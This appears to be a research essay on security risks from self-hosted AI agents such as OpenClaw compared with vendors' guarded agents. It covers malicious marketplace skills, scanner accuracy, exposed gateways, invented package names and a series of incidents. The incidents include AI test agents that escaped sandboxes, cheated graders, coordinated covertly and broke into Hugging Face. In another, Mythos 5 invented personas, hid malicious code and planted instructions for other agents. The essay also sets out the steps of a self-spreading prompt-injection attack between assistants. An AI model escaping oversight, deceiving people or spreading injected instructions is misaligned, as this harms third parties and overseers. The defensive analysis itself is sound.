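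Even the "malicious" label covers more than attacks on the user. One skill with that rating openly advertised ways to get past the tests that websites use to keep bots out. People install it knowingly, and the websites are harmed. This is owner misuse, which a marketplace can make less convenient but can't prevent, since a determined owner can write the same instructions themselves.

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared the scanners' verdicts with human judgments. Their university team collected 65,175 listings on June 22 and kept the 276 skills that had a verdict from every scanner and files exactly matching an archived copy from March. Two reviewers with security experience examined 180 of these without seeing the scanners' results, settled their disagreements, and marked 69 as needing human review. The percentages below are weighted to represent all 276.

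| Scanner | Share of the reviewers' concerns it caught | Share of its flags that reviewers agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| AI-based scanner | 61% | 67% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |
| Pattern search | 22% | 75% |

The reviewers also had concerns about 24% or so of the skills that no scanner had flagged. They flagged anything with a definite concern about privacy, money or similar interests, including honest but careless work, so this figure doesn't measure how many skills are malicious. The 276 skills are also a small group, and an unusual one because their authors hadn't changed them for three months. Still, this is the best independent check of the scanners so far, and it suggests that a "pass" on ClawHub is only weak evidence that a skill is safe.

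Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment, so users usually can't rely on other people's feedback to judge a skill. Of the skills they could read, 85% showed signs of using some sensitive power, most often running shell commands or using the network. A sign may be as slight as a web address in the text, so the 85% indicates how much there is to check and doesn't measure danger.

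Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found five malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May. Two, published on May 17, used the ClawHavoc trick almost unchanged, with a fake prerequisite and a command on a text-sharing site. One had passed the automatic audit, and the other had no verdict yet. A third had its malicious command at the top of a file, followed by 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. Another security company had exposed this skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

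The remaining two skills needed no virus because they used the agent's own actions to benefit their authors. One, a supposed financial adviser, made the agent fetch a list of products from an outside website before answering any question about money, and then recommend them through links that paid the skill's author. The author could change the list at any time after the scan. The other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the author's wallet so that the author could buy a new token before everyone else. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

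Five is a small number and gives no rate, but a larger search found more. *MalSkills* (2026) presents a detector that flagged 620 skills across seven registries, and manual review confirmed 400 of them as malicious. Of those 400, 262 were new discoveries in ClawHub and two other registries that already had security checks.

### Agents open to the internet

Attackers can also reach an agent without using a skill if its owner has opened OpenClaw's gateway, which receives the agent's messages, to the internet. Owners may do this to reach the agent from a phone or to run it on a rented server. Estimates of the number of exposed installations range from about 30,000 to over 135,000.

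These estimates come from sending a request to large numbers of internet addresses and counting the replies that look like OpenClaw. Small differences in method can change the result a lot. A total over several weeks is higher than a one-day count, partly because home connections change address, so the same agent can be counted several times. Scanners also differ in which replies they recognise, and may count decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

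The gateway of an exposed agent may still require a password, so the scans are better at showing how many agents can be reached from the internet than how many can be accessed without a password. The range of counts would be 1% to 4.5% of the 3 million monthly users reported for April, but this is only a rough guide to scale because the counts and the user figure are from different dates and one person may run several copies.

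The scans also miss most of the ways to attack an agent. They can't detect an assistant behind a home router, even though it still reads email from strangers. Li and colleagues describe a cross-site hijacking flaw called ClawJacked, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. In this type of attack, a malicious web page uses the victim's own browser to connect to a program on the same computer. An owner who had never opened the gateway to the internet could have been vulnerable just by visiting such a page.

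Exposure is probably one of the clearer differences between the two kinds of agent, since a coding agent that takes orders from the keyboard has little reason to accept outside connections. But the second premise depends more on how often an unvetted agent runs close to guarded ones. Bitdefender reported hundreds of OpenClaw installations in corporate environments in February, but didn't say how many companies it had looked at. Pogorelec gives a better figure for remote-access tools, a related kind of software. Of more than 1.8 million machines running Acronis's remote-management program, 63.1% had at least one other such tool installed. Some were there for good reasons, and others may have been left over from a previous IT provider. These tools aren't AI agents, but judging by this figure, even professionally managed computers often contain powerful programs that the manager didn't install.

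### Package names that AI models invent

AI models that write code sometimes call for packages that don't exist. An attacker who knows which names a model tends to invent can register one of them and wait for a person or an agent to install it.

Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and checked every package name against the public registries. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that vendors' models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-weight models. The models invented more than 205,000 different names. When the researchers repeated a prompt that had produced an invented name, the same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases. This repetition makes the attack practical, because a name that appears only once is useless to an attacker.

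The vendor models clearly did better than the open-weight models in the test. However, the open-weight models were fairly small, and the gap may have had more to do with size than with who controlled the weights. All the models are also long out of date.

The attack also works on vendors' products. Cawley (2026), in *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked*, reported in July on research into "HalluSquatting", which uses names that AI models invent to take over agents and assemble them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Nine of the most popular AI platforms were susceptible, including OpenClaw and a vendor's product, GitHub Copilot, so using a guarded agent doesn't remove the danger. It is uncertain whether open-weight models still invent more names than vendors' models do, so the 2025 gap is not a safe guide to the current one.

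Whichever company trained the model, much then depends on whether the harness asks before it installs an unfamiliar package.

### Open-weight models without refusals

There is no precise count of published open-weight models that have had their refusals removed. The best scholarly figure is still "thousands", from Casper and colleagues, who cite searches on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for names that advertise the change. These searches may return several versions of the same model, and they miss any model whose publisher gave it a neutral name or never uploaded it.

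Even a precise count of altered models would be of limited use, because a million agents could use one popular model and most of the thousands of others may have hardly any users. Downloading an altered model can also be risky for the owner, since the Acronis research that Pogorelec describes found malware on Hugging Face disguised as models, datasets and AI applications.

### The same counts for vendors' agents

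Hardly anyone has made these measurements for guarded agents. The nearest thing to a comparison is a study by Liu and colleagues, who in January 2026 collected 98,380 skills from two community registries for users of vendors' coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini).

The researchers first searched the skills for suspicious patterns and found them in 4,287. They then ran each of those in an isolated environment with fake passwords and keys to see whether it would try to send them anywhere or do anything else that wasn't advertised, and 762 did. Two of the researchers examined those 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. A single actor made just over half of the 157. The registries removed all of them.

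Koi's 12% for ClawHub is about 75 times the rate Liu and colleagues found in two other registries, while the 0.3% from ClawHub's own review in May is only about twice that rate. Neither ratio reliably shows how much more dangerous ClawHub is. Koi counted during a flood of malicious uploads, while the May review followed large-scale removals and relied on an AI model's verdict. Liu and colleagues used a much stricter test and probably missed some malicious skills, because they ran only those that had already matched a pattern and gave each run at most 60 seconds. The two registries also gathered skills automatically from public code on GitHub, whereas people uploaded theirs directly to ClawHub.

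The study does establish that people who use vendors' agents can pick up malicious skills too. Once installed, such a skill typically runs with all the user's permissions. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which skill files alone were enough to get past Claude Code's protections. A vendor's permission prompts and monitoring may well stop some of these attacks, but counting skills can't show how many.

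OpenClaw may also look worse because it is easier to examine. Its code, marketplace and many of its flaws are public, and its fame attracts researchers. A vendor knows far more than outsiders do about attacks on its customers, and can choose what to publish.

Koi, Bitdefender, Antiy, Acronis and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products, so they gain from large numbers and alarming headlines. Koi's audit ends with an offer to demonstrate its software, and Unit 42 now lists Koi's product among those that protect Palo Alto's customers. The firms' findings may still be correct, and Koi published the name of every skill on its original list, so others could check it. OpenClaw's foundation has the opposite incentive, and its Nvidia collaborators assessed scanners that included Nvidia's own. Xiong and Zhang, who are at a university, also found large disagreements between the scanners, which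 makes that result easier to trust.

The available counts support a limited version of the first premise. In early February 2026, OpenClaw users faced an unusually contaminated marketplace, and some hobbyist agents are visible to attackers in a way that coding agents usually aren't. No one has measured whether attackers take over a larger share of unvetted agents than of guarded ones. A fair comparison would install the same random sample of skills on both kinds of agent, with the settings people really use, and record how many attacks succeed.

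## Incidents from 2023 to 2026 and where each began

Incident reports show the order of events, which counts leave out. The useful questions about each case are how the attacker got in, what an unvetted agent contributed, whether the harm reached guarded agents or their users, and what stopped it. Four of the cases are good tests for policy because each went wrong at a different point: a hijacked release of a coding agent, a booby-trapped copy of another, the malicious skills of the ClawHavoc campaign, and a vendor's own agents that escaped from a test.

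### The Cline release that installed OpenClaw

Cline is a popular coding agent developed by a company, so its users have some reason to trust its updates. Early on February 17, 2026, an intruder published a new version of Cline's command-line program on npm. According to OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the intruder had a stolen publishing token, a saved key that lets its holder release new versions. The only change from the previous release was a line added to one file, which made npm install OpenClaw too. About eight hours later, Cline's developers released a clean version, marked the bad one as obsolete and cancelled the token.

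The attacker got in on Cline's side, through another AI agent, a bot that the project used to sort the bug reports anyone may file on GitHub. According to the security blog grith.ai, which LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) excerpts, the attacker put an instruction for the bot in the title of a report. The bot carried it out, and the attacker ended up with the token. OSV's entry doesn't explain the theft, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that the developers responded by removing the bot, which fits grith.ai's account. Cline had already moved to signed publishing, which relies on short-lived credentials, but Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, concluded from the package's public records that nobody had switched off the old kind of token.

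OpenClaw itself did nothing. The attacker installed the unaltered official version, and Plate found that the installation didn't start its background service. One LWN reader pointed out that OpenClaw also needs access to a model before it can act, and there is no sign that the attacker supplied it. OSV rates the severity as low, and Plate thought the incident was closer to a prank than a serious attack. The attacker could have run any program on developers' machines, and it is unclear why they chose this one, though other readers suggested a joke or a publicity stunt. An ordinary password stealer would have done far more damage, without any unvetted agent.

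The usual figure for the incident is 4,000 downloads. This looks about right, because Cline had 418,545 downloads in the 30 days up to the attack, or roughly 4,650 in an average eight hours. But automated build systems also download packages, so "4,000 developer machines" is probably too high.

The direction of harm matters more to the weakest-link claim than the number does. The second premise requires harm to spread from an unvetted agent to a guarded one or its users. In this incident, a fault in the guarded agent's supply chain instead put an unvetted agent on its users' machines.

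### The Claude Code leak and the fake copies

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. The version it put on npm that day included a debugging file that pointed to a complete copy of the original code, according to the security company Zscaler. The tool that built the package creates such files by default, and nobody had configured it to exclude this one. The leak exposed about 513,000 lines of code covering the whole harness, including the logic behind the permission prompts and more than 20 unreleased features. It didn't include the model's weights, Anthropic's safety systems or any user data.

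Copies of the code appeared on GitHub within hours. Anthropic sent copyright notices against some, but hundreds of public repositories still held the code when Zscaler wrote about it. An agent built from this code is a pirated agent, and its owner can delete the permission prompts.

The attack that followed was cruder than doctoring an agent. A GitHub account offered what it described as a working copy of the leaked code, with "unlocked" enterprise features and no message limits, but the download contained a program named after Claude Code that installed two pieces of malware. Vidar steals saved passwords and other data, and GhostSocks lets strangers send their internet traffic through the victim's machine. Before it was removed, the repository ranked near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code", according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware*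 (2026).

The number of victims is unknown. *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign*, a post on a personal website, reports at least 533 downloads of the latest version of the fake archive. The attacker replaced the archive often, so counting downloads of earlier versions would raise the total, but researchers must have made some of the downloads.

The attackers used the pirated agent only as bait and, according to Trend Micro, another security company, "did not need the source code itself". Malicious repositories appeared within 48 hours of the first headlines, and similar campaigns had already used other fake AI tools to spread the same kinds of malware. Windows Report's *Anthropic Claude Code Leak Triggers Malware Campaign on GitHub* mentions fake OpenClaw installers among the earlier schemes, without giving details. A hobbyist can therefore fall for the same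 trick by downloading OpenClaw from somewhere other than its official source, but an "unlocked" Claude Code has no official source to download from.

As in ClawHavoc, the harm here could spread to a guarded agent. If a teenager on the family computer tries the fake copy to avoid message limits, Vidar may steal the password for the account behind the real coding agent. This route is plausible but remains a guess, because none of these reports follows an actual victim.

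Zscaler also warns that attackers could add backdoors to working copies of the genuine leaked code, and could study its permission logic to find better ways of attacking ordinary Claude Code users, including people who have never touched a pirated copy. Both are predictions, and the campaign Zscaler documented involved neither.

On the day of the leak, attackers also distributed remote-control malware for about three hours through an unrelated, widely used npm package. Zscaler thought that people who updated Claude Code that day through npm, the official route, were at risk.

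### Stolen weights and stolen access

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, in the best-known leak of model weights, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them by torrent, a form of peer-to-peer file sharing. The source was probably an approved researcher or someone who got the files from one, which would mean Meta's safeguard failed as soon as one recipient ignored the terms.

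Meta sent takedown notices to some of the sites that carried the files, but this did not stop the leak because a torrent has no central copy to delete. Within weeks hobbyists were running LLaMA on laptops. In June 2023 two United States senators wrote to Meta with concerns about the model's use for fraud, malware and harassment. It is hard to trace any particular harm to the leak, partly because a lawful substitute soon followed. In July Meta released Llama 2, whose weights almost anyone could download and use, including for business.

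In April 2026 outsiders gained access to a far more capable model, though they did not obtain a copy. Anthropic had limited the model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 40 companies, saying it was unusually good at finding security flaws. A small group from a private Discord chat got in on the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) retells Bloomberg's account in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was from details of Anthropic's past practices that had leaked in an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training company.

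The group backed up its story with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, according to Bloomberg's source, members had used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity. The incident began with a supplier the vendor had chosen and didn't involve an unvetted agent. No harm is known to have resulted.

A vendor can revoke stolen access because the weights stay on its servers. It can cancel the credentials, move the model or block the account, and it can log the intruders' requests until then. None of this was possible with the LLaMA files. But a vendor has to notice the intruders first, and this group still had access when Bloomberg published its report on April 21. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which leaves open whether it had detected the group on its own.

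David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, so a leak was "bound to happen". The arithmetic supports him. If 3,000 people each independently had a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would do so. Lindner also inferred that China must already have the model, but a break-in by a few Discord users is weak evidence for that.

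Lawful open-weight models have made pirated weights much less important for everyday crime, because a criminal who wants a model without refusals can download one and gains little by stealing another. Hugging Face's experience after the July 2026 break-in described below suggests how capable these lawful models have become. Its staff needed a model to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The commercial models they tried first blocked the work because the log was full of attack commands and the vendors' filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Their use was legitimate, but anyone can run the same model without a vendor's filters.

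Stolen weights would still be valuable because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. A stolen copy of a withheld model could give a thief abilities that no lawful download offers yet. Running such a model takes expensive hardware, so governments and organized criminals are more of a worry here than hobbyists. No study seems to have compared the harm done with pirated weights to the harm done with lawful ones.

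### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents ran without the filters that OpenAI puts on its products, in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they escaped through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They looked for answers to the test on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and broke in by combining access keys they found exposed in public with flaws in the site's software. Between July 11 and 13, according to a longer technical report from OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

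Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They did so partly because the test was extremely hard. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents communicated by leaving notes in the package service, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Most had already cheated to get the answers they needed, but believed the grader would also check how they had found them. It didn't, so they gained nothing from the break-in.

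OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving notes and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the notes to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity took down the package service. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its security tests on July 7, but by the next day agents had reached the internet again.

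Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring, then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen keys. When it disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it still didn't know whose agents were responsible, and thought the attacker might have used "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". On July 19, a security alert at OpenAI started the investigation that connected the two events. By then, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own clusters. Someone compiling a list of incidents on July 18 could reasonably have attributed this one to an unvetted agent.

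No unvetted agent took part. The harm spread from a vendor to Hugging Face, where many hobbyists get their models, so it could have reached their agents. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets, and its published software was clean.

The incident counts against the third premise, that the route through unvetted agents matters more than vendors' own failures. But it doesn't show that a customer's guarded agent would behave this way, because OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards for the test. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe, which is plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own product.

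An agent that keeps its trained habits but has no outside filters is in much the same position as a home-built agent on an open-weight model. If such an agent can break into a large company while trying to pass a test, hobbyist agents become a more serious worry as open-weight models improve. OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable abilities soon. A hobbyist would still be unlikely to reproduce the conditions, which included many agents working on near-impossible tasks with enormous computing power.

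### Fake contributors, from xz to Mythos 5

Open-source projects were vulnerable to patient attackers before AI agents were capable. The standard example is xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements. The next year other accounts, probably run by the same person or group, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Collin, who had written about his mental health problems and the limits of an unpaid hobby, made Jia Tan a maintainer.

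In February and March 2024 Jia Tan released two versions of xz with a hidden backdoor, which would have let the attackers run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and reported the backdoor on March 29, before the two versions reached the stable releases of the major Linux distributions.

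No agent was involved. The attackers exploited the project's need for help and wore down the only person who could have checked their work. Volunteer agent projects could have the same weakness, especially skills and other small add-ons with a single author. Vendors also depend on volunteers' packages, so a similar attack could reach vendors' and volunteers' agents at once.

In July 2026 an AI agent tried something similar within four days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a hacking challenge with simulated targets. It had deliberately allowed internet access and kept the vendors' security filters off to see what the models could do. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly questioned the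 code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent files to real people, and one suspicious recipient opened the code in an isolated environment. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test machines and ended all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

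As part of this attack, Mythos 5 planted instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read and obey them. One agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. If the planted instructions had worked, a vendor's model would have compromised both guarded and unvetted agents through channels they all read.

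AISI's report is unusual because it gives totals as well as a description of what happened. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's limits. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, since some agents built on what others had left, so the gap between the models is less certain than it looks.

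The test's design explains some of this behaviour. Faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, and nobody had told it to leave real people alone. But it also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI couldn't say at first how far the agent believed that its targets were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other vendors' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reported that Anthropic judged its model's conduct severe.

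Mythos 5 had been through Anthropic's safety training, so training alone wasn't enough. This matters for home-built agents because trained refusals are the only vendor safeguard an open-weight model starts with. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The same reasoning applies to a home computer, where usually nobody has set up such containment.

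### What never reaches a report

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The review found three cases, which nobody had noticed, in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it on. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, which was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems.

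Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organizations, and neither had detected the intrusion. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. In July Anthropic had attributed the incidents mainly to models believing they were in a simulation. It later withdrew part of that explanation, having decided that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, against considerable evidence.

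Anthropic also tested which of its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on a public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three, and the automatic checks in Claude Code would have blocked two. A home-built agent that calls Anthropic's model still has the filters but not the Claude Code checks, so it keeps the protection that worked better on this small sample. Another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the PyPI case because the model's claim to be in a simulation misled it.

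| Case | Where it began | Unvetted agent's part |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Probably a researcher with an approved copy | None at first; hobbyists later built on the weights |
| xz, 2024 | A volunteer project | None |
| ClawHavoc, 2026 | Malicious skills on ClawHub | The target |
| Cline, 2026 | Cline's own bot and an old token | Installed but idle |
| Fake Claude Code, 2026 | A vendor's leak, then a stranger's download | Bait |
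| Mythos Preview, 2026 | A vendor's contractor | None |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI's internal test | None |
| Mythos 5 at AISI, 2026 | A government test of a vendor's model | None |
| Anthropic's four incidents, 2026 | Tests built by an outside partner | None |

None of the listed cases documents attackers taking over an unvetted agent and then using it against a guarded one. ClawHavoc comes closest, because its malware could steal the keys to a vendor's account. The list may suggest that vendors are the weakest link, but it doesn't establish this.

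But the list favours cases that someone was able to investigate, as well as vendors' incidents, which are bigger news. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had recorded what their agents did and had staff who could spend weeks on the records. Even so, one of Anthropic's incidents went undiscovered for about seven months. The owner of a hijacked assistant might have a log, but probably wouldn't read it, and the attacker can delete it if it's on the same machine. If the assistant passed on a password and a thief used it a month later, the owner would see a strange bank payment and have little reason to suspect the assistant.

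Case reports can't show how often these incidents happen either. Only the AISI and Anthropic reviews give the total number of runs, and their rates differ widely. Agents went beyond the test's limits in 8% of AISI's runs, while the three incidents that Anthropic first reported involved six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. AISI counted less serious actions as well as break-ins, and it had given every agent internet access, whereas Anthropic's total included every run in which a model could have obtained access. Both figures come from tests in which agents were told to break into something with their vendors' filters off, so neither estimates the risk from ordinary use.

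## Experiments on how compromise spreads between agents

Case reports rarely show an attack passing from one agent to another, but experimenters can start an attack and record where it goes. Studies from 2026 leave little doubt that compromise can spread between unvetted agents. They are much less informative about whether the damage reaches guarded agents or the people who use them, which the second premise requires.

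### Attacks that travel in documents

The most thorough study, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), simulates 36 small groups of people who exchange files. Half of the groups work in customer support, software engineering or healthcare, and the rest handle things like parties and household jobs. Each group has 3 to 12 people, and each person has a private assistant with its own files and memory. The assistants can't contact one another. They read, write and edit files when their users ask, and the users pass some of those files to others in the group.

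A run starts with one poisoned document, while everything else is clean. The attack then spreads in a cycle:

1. An assistant reads the poisoned document for its user. It saves the attacker's goal in its memory, along with an instruction to pass the goal on.
2. Later, the user asks for a document about something else. The assistant writes it and includes the attack.
3. In the main version of the attack, the assistant also sends the new document to a server that the attacker runs. The server returns it with a fresh copy of the attack.
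4. The user gives the document to someone else, whose assistant reads it, and the cycle starts again.

The goals ranged from making the assistant believe that its user prefers Coca-Cola to making it run the attacker's software repeatedly. An assistant counted as infected if its memory contained the goal, even if it had lost the instruction to pass the goal on. All the assistants ran in OpenClaw, and all the assistants in a group used the same model.

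| Model | Assistants infected | Runs that infected at least one assistant | Runs with a chain of two or more | Runs with a chain of four or more | Clean assistants that took up the attack on reading an infected document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 24% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% | 100% |

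The gap between the models is wider than the table shows, because most of the DeepSeek-V4-Pro chains were still going when the simulation ended. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that a chain had a 98% chance of reaching the next assistant with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a 71% chance with Luna.

Luna, the only one of the four models that runs solely on its vendor's servers, resisted best. But Kimi-K2.6, which anyone can download, did only somewhat worse. Like Luna, GPT-OSS-120B comes from OpenAI, and it was one of the two weakest. Four models are too few to show that closed models are safer as a class. The Luna assistants also weren't guarded agents, since they ran a vendor's model in OpenClaw's harness.

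Luna's resistance also made the attack more expensive to develop. The researchers had an AI agent search for a version that worked on each model, then tested it on groups and goals the search hadn't used. The search took 109 trial runs and less than $2 in fees for the target model with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 4,002 runs and about $199 with Luna. The researchers gave up on a fifth model, Grok 4.6, after 571 runs, when the attack was reaching a second assistant about a fifth of the time. They expect a longer search would have succeeded, as it did with Luna, but this is a guess. They didn't try the strongest models available.

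More dangerous goals spread less. When every goal involved something like weakening a security control or leaking data, the share of infected Luna assistants fell from 38% to 27%, and only 8% of runs had a chain of four. The share of infected DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistants fell only from 98% to 91%.

The spread was limited mostly because clean assistants seldom read an infected document. Depending on the model, between 18% and 55% of the documents they read carried the attack. Multiplying these shares by the last column of the table gives a chance of infection per document between 12% and 55%. The worked example's 50% chance of transmission was for a whole year, and an office assistant may read several shared documents a day. But the per-document figures can't simply replace the 50%, because they are for spread between assistants of the same kind.

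### Larger groups and the assistants everyone reads

The researchers also ran three groups of 30 people for up to 60 time steps, with three poisoned documents in each group. The attack reached 60–80% of the assistants running on Luna, 77–97% of those on Kimi-K2.6 and 90–100% of those on the other two models. The longest chains were eight assistants deep. The researchers ran each model only once per group, so the percentages are rough.

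More than half of the infected assistants infected no others, and the most active fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. In one run, a document written early infected 14 assistants directly over the next 41 time steps and led to 22 of the run's 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory may not help for long in such a case, because the document is still circulating and can reinfect the assistant.

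Assistants whose documents had many readers were no more likely to accept the attack than others with a similar workload, but they passed it to more people. As in the earlier arithmetic, the danger depends on an assistant's reach as well as its weakness. A careless hobbyist's agent whose files nobody opens may be less dangerous than a better-protected assistant that writes the weekly report for the whole office.

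Early in these runs, each infected assistant infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. An outbreak grows only while this number is above one. If half the readers had agents that never took up the attack, the number would fall to between about 0.7 and 1.1, and the outbreak would tend to die out with three of the four models. This assumes that resistant readers are spread evenly through the group, and the estimates come from three runs per model. Still, the results suggest that guarded agents could shield unvetted ones if they resisted well enough, much as vaccinated people protect their neighbours.

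### Without the attacker's server

The attack is much weaker if the assistants have to carry it themselves. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tests a version with no server on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 30 groups with two runs each. It infected at least one assistant in 38% of runs, a second in 30%, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%. Overall, it infected 21% of the assistants.

These figures count only assistants that remembered both the goal and the instruction to pass it on. By that stricter standard, the main attack infected 71% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistants. The difference can't be attributed entirely to the server, because the models also differed and the researchers spent less effort on the version without the server. They describe their result as a lower bound.

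The chains mostly ended because assistants left the attack out of what they wrote. Infected assistants omitted it from 32% of documents at the first step and from about 65% at the next two. The attack spread most successfully in healthcare groups, where people hand over structured briefings. It reached a second assistant in half of those runs, compared with a tenth of runs in personal productivity groups. A family's files are probably closer to those of the productivity groups, although the type of group made little difference when the server helped.

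The researchers stress that the assistant copies the attack and the server only tidies the result, and their logs do show assistants writing the attack into new files before contacting the server. But if about two thirds of later documents omit the attack when there is no server, the tidying may well keep many outbreaks going. The server also gave the attacker a copy of the files, and at least 96% of infected assistants sent it something. All this depends on OpenClaw letting the agent reach any public website by default, so limiting outgoing traffic could interrupt both the theft and much of the spread.

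Memory is another weak point because OpenClaw doesn't check what the model saves there. The researchers tried an inexpensive classifier that checks whether instructions in the memory seem to come from someone other than the user. It flagged every infected memory from the main attack and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 memories that contained legitimate instructions. It usually misses false beliefs that come without instructions. These might still mislead the owner but are less likely to spread.

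### Attacks that travel in messages

In 2024 Lee and Tiwari demonstrated a prompt that copied itself between directly connected agents, and in 2025 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi published an "AI worm" that spread through email assistants. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, self-copying prompts have since emerged in OpenAI's adversarial training of its own models, though OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation.

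Agents can also persuade one another to adopt a cause. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents in a team with a shared coding job and secretly gave one of them a cause to promote. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model adopted a call for AI systems to dominate humans, but those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. Harmless causes, such as the welfare of whales, spread more widely. Causes spread much less when the first agent could contact only one teammate, who then had to persuade the others.

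In *Mind Viruses*, a short warning in the agents' standing instructions made them almost immune, but *AgentWorm* (2026) found that safety rules in the prompt are neither sufficient nor reliable by themselves. The results may differ because the agents in *Mind Viruses* had to persuade others in conversation, whereas the attack in *AgentWorm* gets into a settings file that the agent already trusts. A warning is worth including in either case.

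### The same attacks on four self-hosted agents

Spread also depends on how easily an attacker can get into an agent and what the attacker can reach from there. Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three similar agents. They installed each agent on its own virtual machine, restored a clean copy before every attack, and used a monitor in the operating system to check whether the attack had worked. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

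| Agent | Design | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Attacks that didn't apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Full range of features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Nanobot | Small program, with its optional sandbox on | 7 | 8 | 1 |
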